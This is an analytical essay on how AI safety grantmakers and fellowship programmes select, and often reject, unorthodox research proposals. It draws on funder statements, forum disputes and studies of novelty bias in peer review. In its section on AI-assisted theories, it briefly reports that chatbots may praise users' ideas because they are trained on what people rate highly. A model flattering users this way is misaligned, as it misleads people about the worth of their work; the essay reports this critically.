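For summer 2025, MATS accepted about half of applicants. It added five named advisors that year, including the theorist Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, and Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who work on cooperation between AI systems. The new advisors gave applicants in the agency track a better chance of finding a reviewer who understood their work.

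Kidd said that MATS had to reject about 80% of the 275 applicants for summer 2026, which would leave about 55, but MATS gives the number of mentors that summer as 100. The difference may arise because some organisations supply whole teams of mentors.

About 30 advisors reviewed the 2026 applicants. By Kidd's account, MATS accepted roughly the top 10% outright and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. About half of the accepted applicants came from the middle group, so if the overall acceptance rate was 20%, about one in five applicants in that group was accepted. Decisions on returning mentors depended on ratings from their former fellows and MATS staff. For new mentors, the staff first listed agendas they thought deserved more support and chose people to cover them, then filled the remaining places on merit.

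This gives unorthodox applicants a real chance, but only if the advisors have not placed them in the bottom 40% and the staff have thought of their agenda. Kidd wants many long shots in the programme, perhaps 20 at a time, though he told The Cognitive Revolution that the field's central ideas were still its best bets.

Kidd said that at least 100 mentor applicants, and perhaps 150, had been good enough but were rejected, and that he had passed their names to other programmes over the previous few years. When good applicants far outnumber places, even a slight preference for some agendas over others can determine who gets in.

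The mix of research has changed less than the number of applicants. Interpretability's share of fellows fell from 44% in winter 2023–24 to 23% a year later, and it made up about 26% of the programme in January 2026. Agency made up 13% of fellows in winter 2024–25 and about 12% of the programme in January 2026.

Later cohorts will be harder to compare, because MATS has replaced the old tracks with broader ones. Evaluations, control and much of interpretability now belong to an Empirical track, while a Theory track covers questions that experiments on today's models may not settle. MATS has hosted streams on agent foundations, AI welfare and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. Since August 2026, it has also invited experienced researchers who are founding new agendas to apply for a residency.

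The Theory track shows that MATS does accept mentors with unorthodox agendas. But one of its streams belongs to the Alignment Research Center, which has been prominent in the field for years, and an unknown theorist would find it much harder to convince the advisors.

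## Why unorthodox proposals are refused

MATS has published how many would-be mentors it rejected, but not its advisors' reasons. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, often answered questions in public about why they turned people down. Their answers are useful because an acceptance rate doesn't show whether people were refused for good or bad reasons.

### Four kinds of reason

Reviewers may refuse a proposal because it contains an error, such as a proof that fails or an experiment that can't measure what it's meant to. They may also refuse sound work that would make AI no safer even if it succeeded completely. They refuse some proposals because they lack the time, expertise or evidence about the applicant to assess them, and others because they reject a premise, such as the claim that current methods will fail on superintelligent systems.

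When a reviewer refuses a proposal because of an error or a missing link in its argument, the refusal is evidence that the proposal is weak, as long as the reviewer is right about the flaw. The refusal is much weaker evidence when the reviewer can't assess the proposal or rejects its premises, though the proposal may be just as bad. False rejections are most likely in these cases.

In late 2020, one of the fund's managers listed recurring reasons for refusing proposals, leaving out obvious misfits. The table sorts the reasons that apply to research.

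| Reason for refusal | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| The applicant's earlier research on similar topics wasn't very good | Closest to error |
| The method is not a promising way to answer the question | Error or rejected premises |
| The question isn't important | Missing link or rejected premises |
| The real bottleneck is somewhere else | Missing link or rejected premises |
| The project would help in the medium term but not the long term | Missing link or rejected premises |
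| The project needs exceptional execution, and the applicant has no track record and no trusted referee | Reviewer can't assess it |

Most of these reasons for refusal are ambiguous. A reviewer who calls a question unimportant may mean that the applicant never explained why it matters, or that the reviewer doesn't believe the explanation. One way to find out is to ask someone who shares the applicant's premises. If a theorist who also expects current methods to fail can't see how the work would help, the explanation is missing. If only people who expect current methods to succeed find the work pointless, the disagreement is about premises.

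The ambiguity affects most of the fund's decisions. According to the same manager, the fund made most of these refusals because it doubted that the project would be valuable enough even if done well, and a minority because it doubted that the applicant would do it well. Sometimes the fund thought a project could be good but had better ones to pay for.

Another manager said the most common problem was irrelevance, as when a local charity asked for money to help people recycle. Refusals like this lower the acceptance rate but aren't evidence for or against conformity.

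Many applicants never learned why the fund had refused them. For a time, the fund told applicants in its rejection email that it had too many applications to give feedback. It later gave feedback on a subset of applications that its managers were actively interested in. An applicant whose programme interested no manager therefore had little chance to find out that a link was missing and supply it.

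### Applicants without references

In 2019, a reader noticed that most recipients of the fund's grants for independent AI safety research had little or no online presence. The reader would have preferred to fund people who posted good ideas on LessWrong, and named five, including John Wentworth, who later wrote the essay on streetlighting. A manager replied that the fund would be excited to support such people but that few applied. Some grantees had come to the fund because another manager had done a lot of networking.

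One of the five described applying to the fund once, without much effort, and being declined. This person was about to apply seriously but still had no references, because they didn't know many researchers. They guessed that people who post online are slightly more isolated than average, since others can get feedback by talking to colleagues. If so, public writing was the best evidence these people could offer, but it helped only if a grantmaker read it.

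Newcomers didn't need a record in AI safety. When a physicist asked about this after the 2020 answers, the manager said that some of the fund's most valuable grants paid able people to move in from other fields. She judged such applicants by their work in their own field, their credentials and references, whether the proposal made sense, and her impression from talking to them. Her standard was lower than for research proposals from people she already knew, because a newcomer who turned out well might do a lifetime of good research. This approach is more helpful to an outsider who wants to learn than to one who arrives with a programme and wants money to lead it.

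The fund's managers also had little time, with most working on it for 3 to 10 hours a week alongside another job. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34 to 263. The acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%, so the overload didn't simply lead to a higher refusal rate. But changes in the mix of applicants could still hide a harsher standard for unfamiliar work.

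In 2019, any of the fund's managers could veto a grant. By late 2020, the fund gave a lot of weight to a single manager's enthusiasm, and had made many grants that at least one other manager thought were not good enough. By 2023, each application usually went to only one manager, and the chair gave a second opinion. An unusual proposal no longer had to convince a committee, but its chances depended heavily on which manager received it. One former manager wrote that year that they had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision.

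### Does weak work damage a field?

In the 2020 discussion, a reader suggested that the fund support anyone above a certain level of talent and worry less about the project. One of the fund's managers gave a further reason for caution, which was that weak work lowers the quality of a young field and attracts more weak work. The manager said that able people look at the existing work, decide that the researchers are amateurs and stay away. The manager's example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which has never attracted much scientific attention or money. The manager doubted that most weak grants would do so much harm, but expected them to affect who joined the field.

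The reader replied that proposals are harder to judge than finished papers, and that academics often misjudge even those. They cited a list of 34 cases in which peer reviewers had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. They thought people would forget most weak work. They also feared that a funder who asks what others will consider good, instead of what is good, will encourage herd behaviour.

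That last objection is the most serious. Reviewers who worry about their field's reputation can mark a proposal down for looking strange, even when they find no fault in it. But the manager was right that a weak project can do harm beyond using up its grant. In the earlier example with invented numbers, that harm would mean a strong project has to be worth more to justify looser standards.

The argument was also stronger in 2020, when safety papers were rare at the leading machine learning conferences. They are now well established there, so a newcomer will see plenty of competent work, and one odd grant will hardly affect their opinion of the field.

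### What funders have written since 2024

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund described nine applications that it had narrowly accepted or refused, changing the details to protect the applicants. The four for technical AI safety proposed to study deceptive behaviour in language models, build a benchmark for goal-directedness, replace parts of an interpretability tool with readable programs, and develop a way to predict how AI systems will behave. None proposed a new theory of alignment. The four applicants had published research or worked on evaluations before.

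Unorthodox proposals may be missing from the fund's nine cases because they were clearly accepted, or because a truly unusual programme is hard to disguise, so their absence doesn't show that they never get close to the threshold. The fund didn't say which of the nine it had accepted, as one reader complained, or what had counted against the others. The cases do show that applicants with good records and conventional topics also risked refusal, and an unorthodox applicant had to compete with them.

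Some later refusals had nothing to do with the research. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh wrote that many of the grants he found most exciting were legally awkward, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy. Others created reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time, he came to consider only grants the centre could handle. People outside institutions are more likely to need an awkward grant, so this could hurt unorthodox leads even if every reviewer likes their ideas.

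Larger funders have more money than they can place. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can vet the opportunities. A funder in this position will leave many proposals unassessed. Coefficient Giving closed its Request for Proposals for AI governance in January 2026, which freed up staff time but left programmes the staff hadn't thought of with one fewer place to apply.

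EA Funds took the opposite approach with its new fund in August 2026. The fund takes applications from anyone at any time because EA Funds expects a meaningful share of the best grants to be for projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. It has promised quarterly reports explaining some of its grants, but it hasn't promised to explain refusals, which would be more useful for judging conformity.

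### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is an online, part-time programme in which people propose research projects and the camp finds teams for them. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), Remmelt and Linsefors announced that they were running the current edition without funding and couldn't do so again. That edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, from agent foundations to copyright litigation.

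Unusually, Linda Linsefors accepted any lead whose project had a reasonable plan, a consistent account of how it might reduce risk, and no large danger of doing harm. She believed the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of, and that people should follow their own ideas. In effect, she refused projects for errors and missing steps, but not for premises she disagreed with.

Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. He looked at the leads and teams for an upcoming edition, probably the one in 2023, and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He thought the fund's earlier grants to the camp had been good, but the leads now seemed much worse, so he didn't want to rely on the camp's past results.

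Several alumni disagreed in the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. One, who had donated €5,000, said the project he began there was continuing at Apollo Research. He also said about four of the six people on his interpretability team there had attended a camp. From a brief look, he thought the new projects were no worse on average than those from his year, even though established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Another found the camp less useful than MATS but about 50 times cheaper, apparently per participant.

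A critic named Thomas suspected that funders had good reasons for refusing. He argued that MATS and similar programmes now attracted the best people, and he found only two papers from the camp since 2022, neither at a top venue. Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value lay in training. She also argued that MATS-style programmes are enough only if top talent is all that matters and MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting.

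Linsefors cited participants who later got into MATS as evidence that the camp finds people whom selective programmes miss. But they may have become ready only during the camp, in which case an earlier rejection would have been correct.

Habryka's assessment is better evidence for the quality explanation than Thomas's because Habryka had looked at the proposals, whereas prestige and paper counts are substitutes for doing so. But he didn't say publicly what was wrong with particular projects, so an outsider can't tell whether he found errors, saw no link to safety or disagreed with the premises.

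The objections to projects run by the other organiser, Remmelt Ellen, were more clearly about their premises. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, so he accepted only projects that aimed to stop or restrict AI development. One commenter thought all of Linsefors's projects were good or fine, but worried that Ellen's would make people in AI safety look crazy or careless. In a later fundraiser, a potential donor said the aim of stopping AI made them hesitant.

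AI Safety Camp survived. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, including matching money. Funders therefore disagreed about the camp, though the grant doesn't show which of them was right.

Thomas also objected that Ellen kept promoting the work of Forrest Landry, who argues that there are fundamental limits to controlling advanced AI. Thomas was 90% sure that Landry's work was crankery, and quoted Paul Christiano's opinion that the whole scientific community would probably agree. Ellen answered that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Landry $170,000, and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument with him. Ellen suggested that hostile readers might have spent little time on the argument or disliked its conclusion, but admitted sharing some posts before they were ready.

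Ellen thought readers tend to dismiss work that comes from a stranger, needs counterintuitive reasoning and reaches an unwelcome conclusion. In his view, an author can overcome any two of these obstacles, but overcoming all three is very hard. This is plausible, but it would apply to most cranks as well as to many unorthodox leads. Critics believed Landry's argument was wrong, while Ellen believed they hadn't understood it. Settling this would take a specialist who understands the argument and checks it for a faulty step, since neither a grant nor a hostile reception can show whether it is sound.

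### Paying for work that nobody can specify yet

Some applicants can't meet an ordinary funder's requirements because they haven't yet found an idea to develop. Two people argued about this in the 2024 discussion of MATS's study of talent needs. One wanted funders to pay PhD students to look for new approaches to the core problems of aligning AGI, and criticised the terms of the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which supports PhD students working on existential safety.

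The fellowship's requirements included a technical specification of the proposed research. The critic objected that the aim was to buy something nobody could yet specify. They thought it reasonable to also require a supervisor who would support the work, but guessed that only one or two of the dozen or so listed professors they knew of would happily support truly exploratory research. The critic wanted funders to say outright that journals, conferences and professors couldn't judge success, because no academic institution was aimed at these problems.

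The other person made grants through Manifund and worked on bringing newcomers into the field. They pointed out that a PhD guarantees some mentorship from a supervisor who has reasons to want the student to succeed. Even if funders had far more money, the grantmaker wasn't convinced they should give promising young researchers one to three years' pay with no questions asked, because the researchers might achieve little without mentors, useful feedback, support and sometimes access to the latest models.

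A similar disagreement had come up at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020. A reader supposed that people who apply for independent grants want autonomy and need little direction. A fund manager replied that mentorship had made a big difference to some of them.

Requiring a specification excludes exploratory work before anyone has judged it, so some good proposals will be rejected. But a funder who drops the requirement has little to judge except the person, which favours applicants with good references. As a compromise, the funder could ask applicants to state the problem clearly and say what would make them give up. An exploratory researcher can usually do both, and a reviewer could use the answers to check for a missing link without knowing the method.

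### AI-assisted theories since 2025

Reviewers now have another reason to distrust unfamiliar theories, because chatbots help people produce them in large numbers. In July 2025, Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive" process they had discovered while talking to a language model. Their evidence was usually output from a model role-playing as a self-aware AI.

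*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* lists a new framework for AI alignment among the typical results of the chatbot conversations it describes. According to the guide, developers train chatbots partly on what people rate highly, so a chatbot may praise an idea because the user seems to want praise. A paper written with a chatbot's help reads much the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless ones, so they stop reading when they recognise the style. The guide accepts that some good ideas will go unread as a result.

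Quick rejection is a rational response to the volume of posts. One moderator says that LessWrong gets about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and that moderators spend 5 to 15 minutes a day rejecting them, or about 25 to 75 seconds each. If a fair reading took half an hour, reading them all would take six hours a day.

LessWrong does not let first-time writers use any AI-generated text. One of its standard rejection notices gives the reason "Not obviously not Language Model". It adds that people who have developed ideas about philosophy, physics or AI in long conversations with a chatbot will most likely not get approval to post on those subjects. The moderators may well be right about nearly all of these people, but they are refusing to assess the ideas.

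Other institutions have also introduced filters:

- SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, paused submissions about AI in November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, wrote that it turned such papers away for about three months, with some exceptions, partly to relieve its moderators.
- In March 2026, LessWrong extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score too high on an AI detector, and said it would lower the threshold. Authors can still include AI-written text in labelled blocks.
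- The EA Forum (2026) began labelling posts by detector score in July. Under its earlier disclosure rule, some honest users had declared AI help unnecessarily, while others had disguised low-effort AI posts by claiming to have edited them heavily.
- Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which since September 2026 has invited founders to start new safety organisations, automatically removes submissions that appear AI-generated, according to Manifund.

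The filters are hardest on sincere outsiders. Someone whose English is poor may use a chatbot to translate an original idea, but *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* advises that broken English would probably put readers off less than the chatbot's version. Explaining in detail how one used AI doesn't help much, because many bad submissions include the same explanation. One outsider, working on a theory in the style of early cybernetics, said that AI had only helped to organise their reasoning. The experts they wrote to never replied, and the outsider supposed that these experts were swamped by nonsense that looked similar to the outsider's work.

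Established researchers have an easier time. LessWrong admitted that before March 2026 it had enforced its rule fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones. When interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked whether he would have to label posts he had dictated and then edited with AI help, moderators looked at four of them and found no problem. They also offered to check other authors' posts before publication, but an unknown author has no popular posts to support a claim of careful editing.

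*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, published in September 2025, tells outsiders how to test their work. They should first ask a different model for criticism, without revealing that the idea is theirs. Then they should state a testable, quantitative hypothesis, register its predictions in advance and run an experiment. They should ask people for feedback only after that, with the shortest and clearest summary they can write. The article also warns readers not to dismiss an idea merely because AI was involved, which is even better advice now that models are far more capable.

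A commenter objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment of this kind. The guide exempts pure mathematics, but much unorthodox alignment theory is neither pure mathematics nor ready for an experiment. The commenter proposed asking instead whether authors know the current state of the field and have worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. This test would be fairer to theorists, but reviewers would need longer to apply it.

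It is unclear how many good ideas the filters have stopped. LessWrong displays its rejected posts on a public page, so specialists could read a random sample and count the ones that deserved consideration. They would need a large sample, since even one good post in a thousand would mean several a year at the rate Raemon reported.

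## Experiments on how reviewers treat novelty

A reviewer's written reason for rejecting a proposal doesn't show whether they would have scored it higher if its ideas had been familiar. Researchers who study science funding have tried to find out through one large experiment and many analyses of funders' and journals' records. They studied other sciences, mostly medicine, so the closing paragraphs cover how far their findings apply to alignment.

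### A randomised experiment with medical grants

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on an endocrine disease and received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and by a single author. The 12 best won $2,500 each and shaped a later call for proposals worth $1 million.

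The evaluators were 142 of the school's researchers, who averaged 101 publications each. Some had published on the disease and others had no connection with it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. They didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, so reputation should have had little effect.

A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard vocabulary for medical research, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues then measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 10 of them were new, its novelty would be 15%. This measure detects unusual combinations of known subjects, but it would miss an entirely new concept, because the vocabulary would have no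 keyword for it.

More novel proposals scored lower overall. After statistical adjustments, the estimated gap between the least and most novel proposals was 2.67 points. At low levels of novelty, however, scores rose as novelty increased, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, gives a smaller estimate. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, enough to drop it about 7 places out of 150. For the same increase in novelty, the 2016 estimate comes to nearly 0.8 points. The estimated penalty therefore depends heavily on how one measures and adjusts.

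The adjustments matter because the experiment randomized only which evaluators scored which proposals. A proposal can't be made more novel without changing something else about it, so Boudreau and colleagues tried to compare proposals of similar quality, using each author's publications and citations along with the proposal's topic, length and references. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, whose proposals received 689 of the scores. Without adjustments, the gap was 0.25 points, small enough to be chance.

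The novel proposals may have been better in other ways, which hid the penalty until the adjustments removed those advantages. The adjustments explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate allowance for every proposal would have, so they probably left out little that mattered to the evaluators. But the evaluators' scores aren't a measure of true quality, and nobody followed the projects to see how they turned out. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledged that very novel proposals might really have had lower expected value, so the experiment doesn't rule out the quality explanation.

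Any extra difficulty in carrying out novel projects seems to justify only a small part of the penalty. When the 2012 analysis compared proposals that evaluators had rated equally feasible, the penalty shrank by only 23%. Even that figure may be too high, since an evaluator who dislikes a proposal for its strangeness may also rate it as less feasible.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant pairings. This is the experiment's firmest result, because here the random pairing does establish cause. Boudreau and colleagues think the scores were lower because specialists notice more flaws. If specialists had been protecting their own fields, they should have been hardest on proposals that were both close and novel, and they weren't.

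This may be why interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate among MATS's mentor applicants. The result also means that adding specialists to a panel wouldn't necessarily help unorthodox applicants, although the specialists might make better-informed judgements.

### Records from other funders and journals

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises two European studies that also found a penalty for novelty. In a Swiss funding programme, scientists who did novel work received lower ratings and were less likely to win grants. At the European Research Council, applicants with a record of risky publications succeeded less often, even if they also had highly cited papers. Someone with such a record can still submit a cautious proposal, so these studies are better evidence of how reviewers treat applicants than of how they treat ideas.

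In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared renewal rates for the riskiest and least risky tenths of grants.

| Kind of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the least risky |
|---|---|
| Work that disrupts earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 percentage points lower |
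| Extreme outcomes, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 points lower |
| A move away from the scientist's own earlier research | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics unlike those of other scientists in the field | 4.0 points lower |

The last measure is the closest to an unorthodox programme, and it had the smallest penalty. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately and found that it was associated with higher renewal rates. But everyone in their data had already won a grant, and they expect the penalty for risk would look larger if the data included applicants who had never won one. They add in their current abstract that the penalty was larger for new investigators.

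They also found that patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. This suggests that reviewers may have set the bar too high for risky work, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the average quality of accepted projects is a poor guide to the quality of those narrowly rejected.

A contrary result comes from a study of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) analysed 13,520 proposals, of which the foundation funded 16.8%. They measured novelty by how unusual a proposal's combination of references was, and found no significant relationship with funding. They took this as support for the view that funders select conventional ideas, but it does not show that novel proposals were penalised.

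The share of promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" did predict success. An increase of one percentage point was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. More novel proposals used more of these words. An unorthodox applicant who writes modestly might be at a disadvantage, though this doesn't prove that the words persuaded anyone.

Journals seem to favour novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. An earlier version of the paper compared two life science journals. At the leading one, the acceptance rate was 18.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth, while the middle-tier journal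 showed no preference.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what the studies measured. A project can be novel without being risky, as when a scientist applies a reliable method to a new organism. Reviewers may welcome this kind of novelty but avoid anything likely to fail. In *Peer review*, which reports an experiment with mock reviews, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

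In the medical experiment, scores rose with novelty and then fell. A study that tests only for a steady rise or fall could find no effect, because the rise and the fall cancel out. So the Novo Nordisk result may be compatible with a penalty for the most novel proposals.

The studies also covered different stages of research. A journal reviewer can check a novel paper's results, whereas a grant reviewer has to guess whether there will be any. Misha Teplitskiy made this point in the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), warning that novel ideas may still fare worse at earlier stages. The papers in his study had already passed those stages, so they were probably better than the average novel idea.

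Finally, people choose what to submit and where. Scientists who expect a penalty for novelty may send a funder their safest idea, leaving only the most convincing novel proposals in its records. Authors probably send their best novel work to leading journals, which could explain why the leading life science journal appeared to favour novelty and the middle-tier one didn't. Pairing reviewers at random doesn't solve this either, because it happens only after people have applied.

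None of these studies shows that penalizing novelty is a mistake. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that the novelty of 8,715 funded education projects was only weakly and unevenly related to later publications and citations. Patent research cited by Boudreau and colleagues found that novel combinations succeeded less often on average but produced a disproportionate share of breakthroughs. Reviewers could therefore be right about the typical novel proposal and still reject the few that would lead to breakthroughs.

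### Golden tickets compared with funding the runners-up

A golden ticket lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel would reject it, on the theory that a lone enthusiast may know something the others don't. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (September 2026), Wang found no study that had tested the rule against other ways of making the same number of awards. Wang simulated such a test with 10,625 submissions that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang used ICLR's published reviewer scores to work out which rejected papers each rule would have rescued, then counted how often other researchers cited those papers within two years.

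To imitate a golden ticket, Wang ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 would rank high. To imitate funding the runners-up, Wang took the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Each rule selected the same number of rejected papers, equal to 10% of the papers the conference had accepted that year. Wang compared each rule's selections with a lottery, using each paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions.

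| Rule | Rejected papers it rescues | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Runners-up | Highest average score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Best single review | Highest individual score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Disagreement | Widest spread of scores | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Simulated golden ticket | One score well above the rest | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

The runners-up beat the golden ticket by 7.75 points, and the golden ticket did about as well as picking at random. The rule based on the best single review lost its advantage once Wang adjusted for the average score. It had done well only because papers with one very high score tend to have high averages too.

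Wang also matched pairs of papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the bar for acceptance. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was close to zero, so a lone supporter's high score apparently didn't help predict citations beyond what the average already showed.

This conclusion assumes that reviewers' scores show how they would use a golden ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully, or act on knowledge that the scores don't capture. Wang couldn't limit each reviewer to one ticket, because ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for every paper.

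Wang also could not find a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. If those papers did as well as the average rejected paper, the runners-up would still be 5.7 points ahead. About a third of the papers chosen by golden ticket had no record, and these would have to average roughly 17 points better than assumed to close the gap, which seems unlikely but possible.

The ranking could also change with the number of places. Real golden tickets may well rescue only 1% as many papers as are accepted. When each rule rescued that few, the runners-up led by 6.9 points, but the interval ran from −3.5 to 18.0, so it is unclear which rule was better.

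The result could reverse if a funder cares mainly about breakthroughs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average runner-up is worth 1 and the average golden-ticket choice is worth 0.8, leaving breakthroughs aside. If a breakthrough is worth 100, the golden ticket is the better rule if it raises the chance of one by more than 0.2 percentage points. Among the 686 papers each rule selected, that would be one or two extra breakthroughs, which would hardly affect the average citation percentile. Wang acknowledges that the study provides no evidence about such rare successes.

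Two years may also be too soon to recognise them. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited when citations were counted over only a short period. According to Social Science Space's summary, moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage. But extending the ICLR count to three years increased the golden ticket's deficit from 11.0 to 12.2 points for papers up to 2022.

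Some evidence is more encouraging for people who would back divisive proposals. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour those on which reviewers disagree. Wang cites a study that found no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, reports a choice experiment in which scientists preferred to fund projects with more disagreement among reviewers, especially in subjects they knew well. This preference weakened as budgets tightened.

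Golden tickets may still do little to offset a novelty penalty. In both the medical experiment and the study of 49 journals, reviewers disagreed no more about novel work than about other work. If everyone on a panel marks an unfamiliar idea down by a similar amount, often no reviewer will like it enough to use a golden ticket on it. Funding the runners-up wouldn't help much either, since a large penalty could push the proposal well below them.

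### Would alignment funders behave the same way?

Alignment funders often judge early plans, as the medical evaluators did, and a penalty for novelty seems most likely at this stage. But the medical proposals mostly combined known subjects within an established science. Many unorthodox alignment programmes instead start from a different account of the problem, and reviewers who reject that account may see little value in the work. Journals appear to favour novelty, but this gives little reason for optimism about these programmes because, according to Teplitskiy, the novel research that journals favour is well situated in the existing literature.

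The lack of an agreed measure of success in alignment would probably strengthen the penalty too, because an alignment funder may never learn that it refused the right programme, whereas a medical funder can eventually learn whether a neglected idea led to a treatment. Without such a measure, it is also hard to apply the golden-ticket result to alignment. Citations would favour interpretability over agent foundations because far more people write papers on interpretability, so a similar study of alignment could end up measuring popularity rather than merit.

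Having few reviewers can also soften the effect of a novelty penalty on a borderline proposal, because random variation in their scores averages out less. Suppose a proposal deserves exactly the score needed for funding but loses half a point for novelty, and individual scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about as much as in the medical experiment. A single reviewer would pass the proposal about 38% of the time, instead of 50% without the penalty. If 14 reviewers averaged their scores, it would pass only 14% of the time.

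A larger panel averages out random differences between reviewers but not a bias they share. An unorthodox proposal that this bias would leave just short of the funding bar therefore has a better chance with a small panel, or with one of the alignment funders that let a single backer decide. A proposal strong enough to clear the bar despite the bias would do better with a larger panel.

Because alignment has few reviewers, it also has few specialists in any unorthodox programme. If the medical result holds here, non-specialists will miss some of the programme's flaws and score it more generously, which would offset part of the novelty penalty. But the medical evaluators all came from related fields. An engineer who tests language models may be much further from a theorist's work, and might refuse to score it.

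Some alignment funders look for neglected ideas and expect most of their speculative grants to fail. This should weaken the penalty for novelty but may not remove it. The medical school had also encouraged "out of the box" proposals, and its evaluators still gave the most novel ones lower scores.

The most important difference is probably that alignment funders often know the applicant or someone who does, whereas the medical evaluators had only the text. A trusted researcher can therefore get support for an idea that the funder doesn't fully understand more easily than an unknown applicant with the same idea. A Japanese study that Ke and colleagues summarise found a similar divide, in which competitive funding was associated with more novel research among high-status scientists but less novel research among low-status ones. If alignment works the same way, the penalty for novelty could be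 small for established researchers who change direction but severe for newcomers who might become research leads.

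## Programmes and funding rules meant to support unorthodox leads

If newcomers with unfamiliar ideas face the harshest penalty, funders can give them time to develop those ideas or require fewer people to approve a grant. Organisations in AI safety have tried both. None ran a controlled experiment, but their programmes provide the best evidence so far on what happens when funders set money aside for unorthodox work.

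### Refine

The most direct attempt was Refine, a research incubator that Adam Shimi ran from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted to produce more researchers like Wentworth, Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, with radically different agendas of their own.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) attributes the field's shortage of unorthodox approaches to three obstacles facing newcomers. Most learn alignment from mentors and pick up their way of seeing the problem. Many also believe, wrongly, it argues, that they must first master advanced mathematics, machine learning or the whole alignment literature. Those who start alone get almost no feedback, because it comes mainly from other researchers and they don't know any.

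Shimi selected people first for resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. The five participants got a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how researchers reason about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas. Shimi discussed each idea's assumptions and failings with its author, who then either developed it further or wrote it up and started another. He acted as a generalist mentor who could comment on almost any approach, so that participants wouldn't simply adopt a specialist's agenda. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Kosoy, agreed to assess some of the work.

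A few weeks after Refine ended, two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working an idea out, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022).

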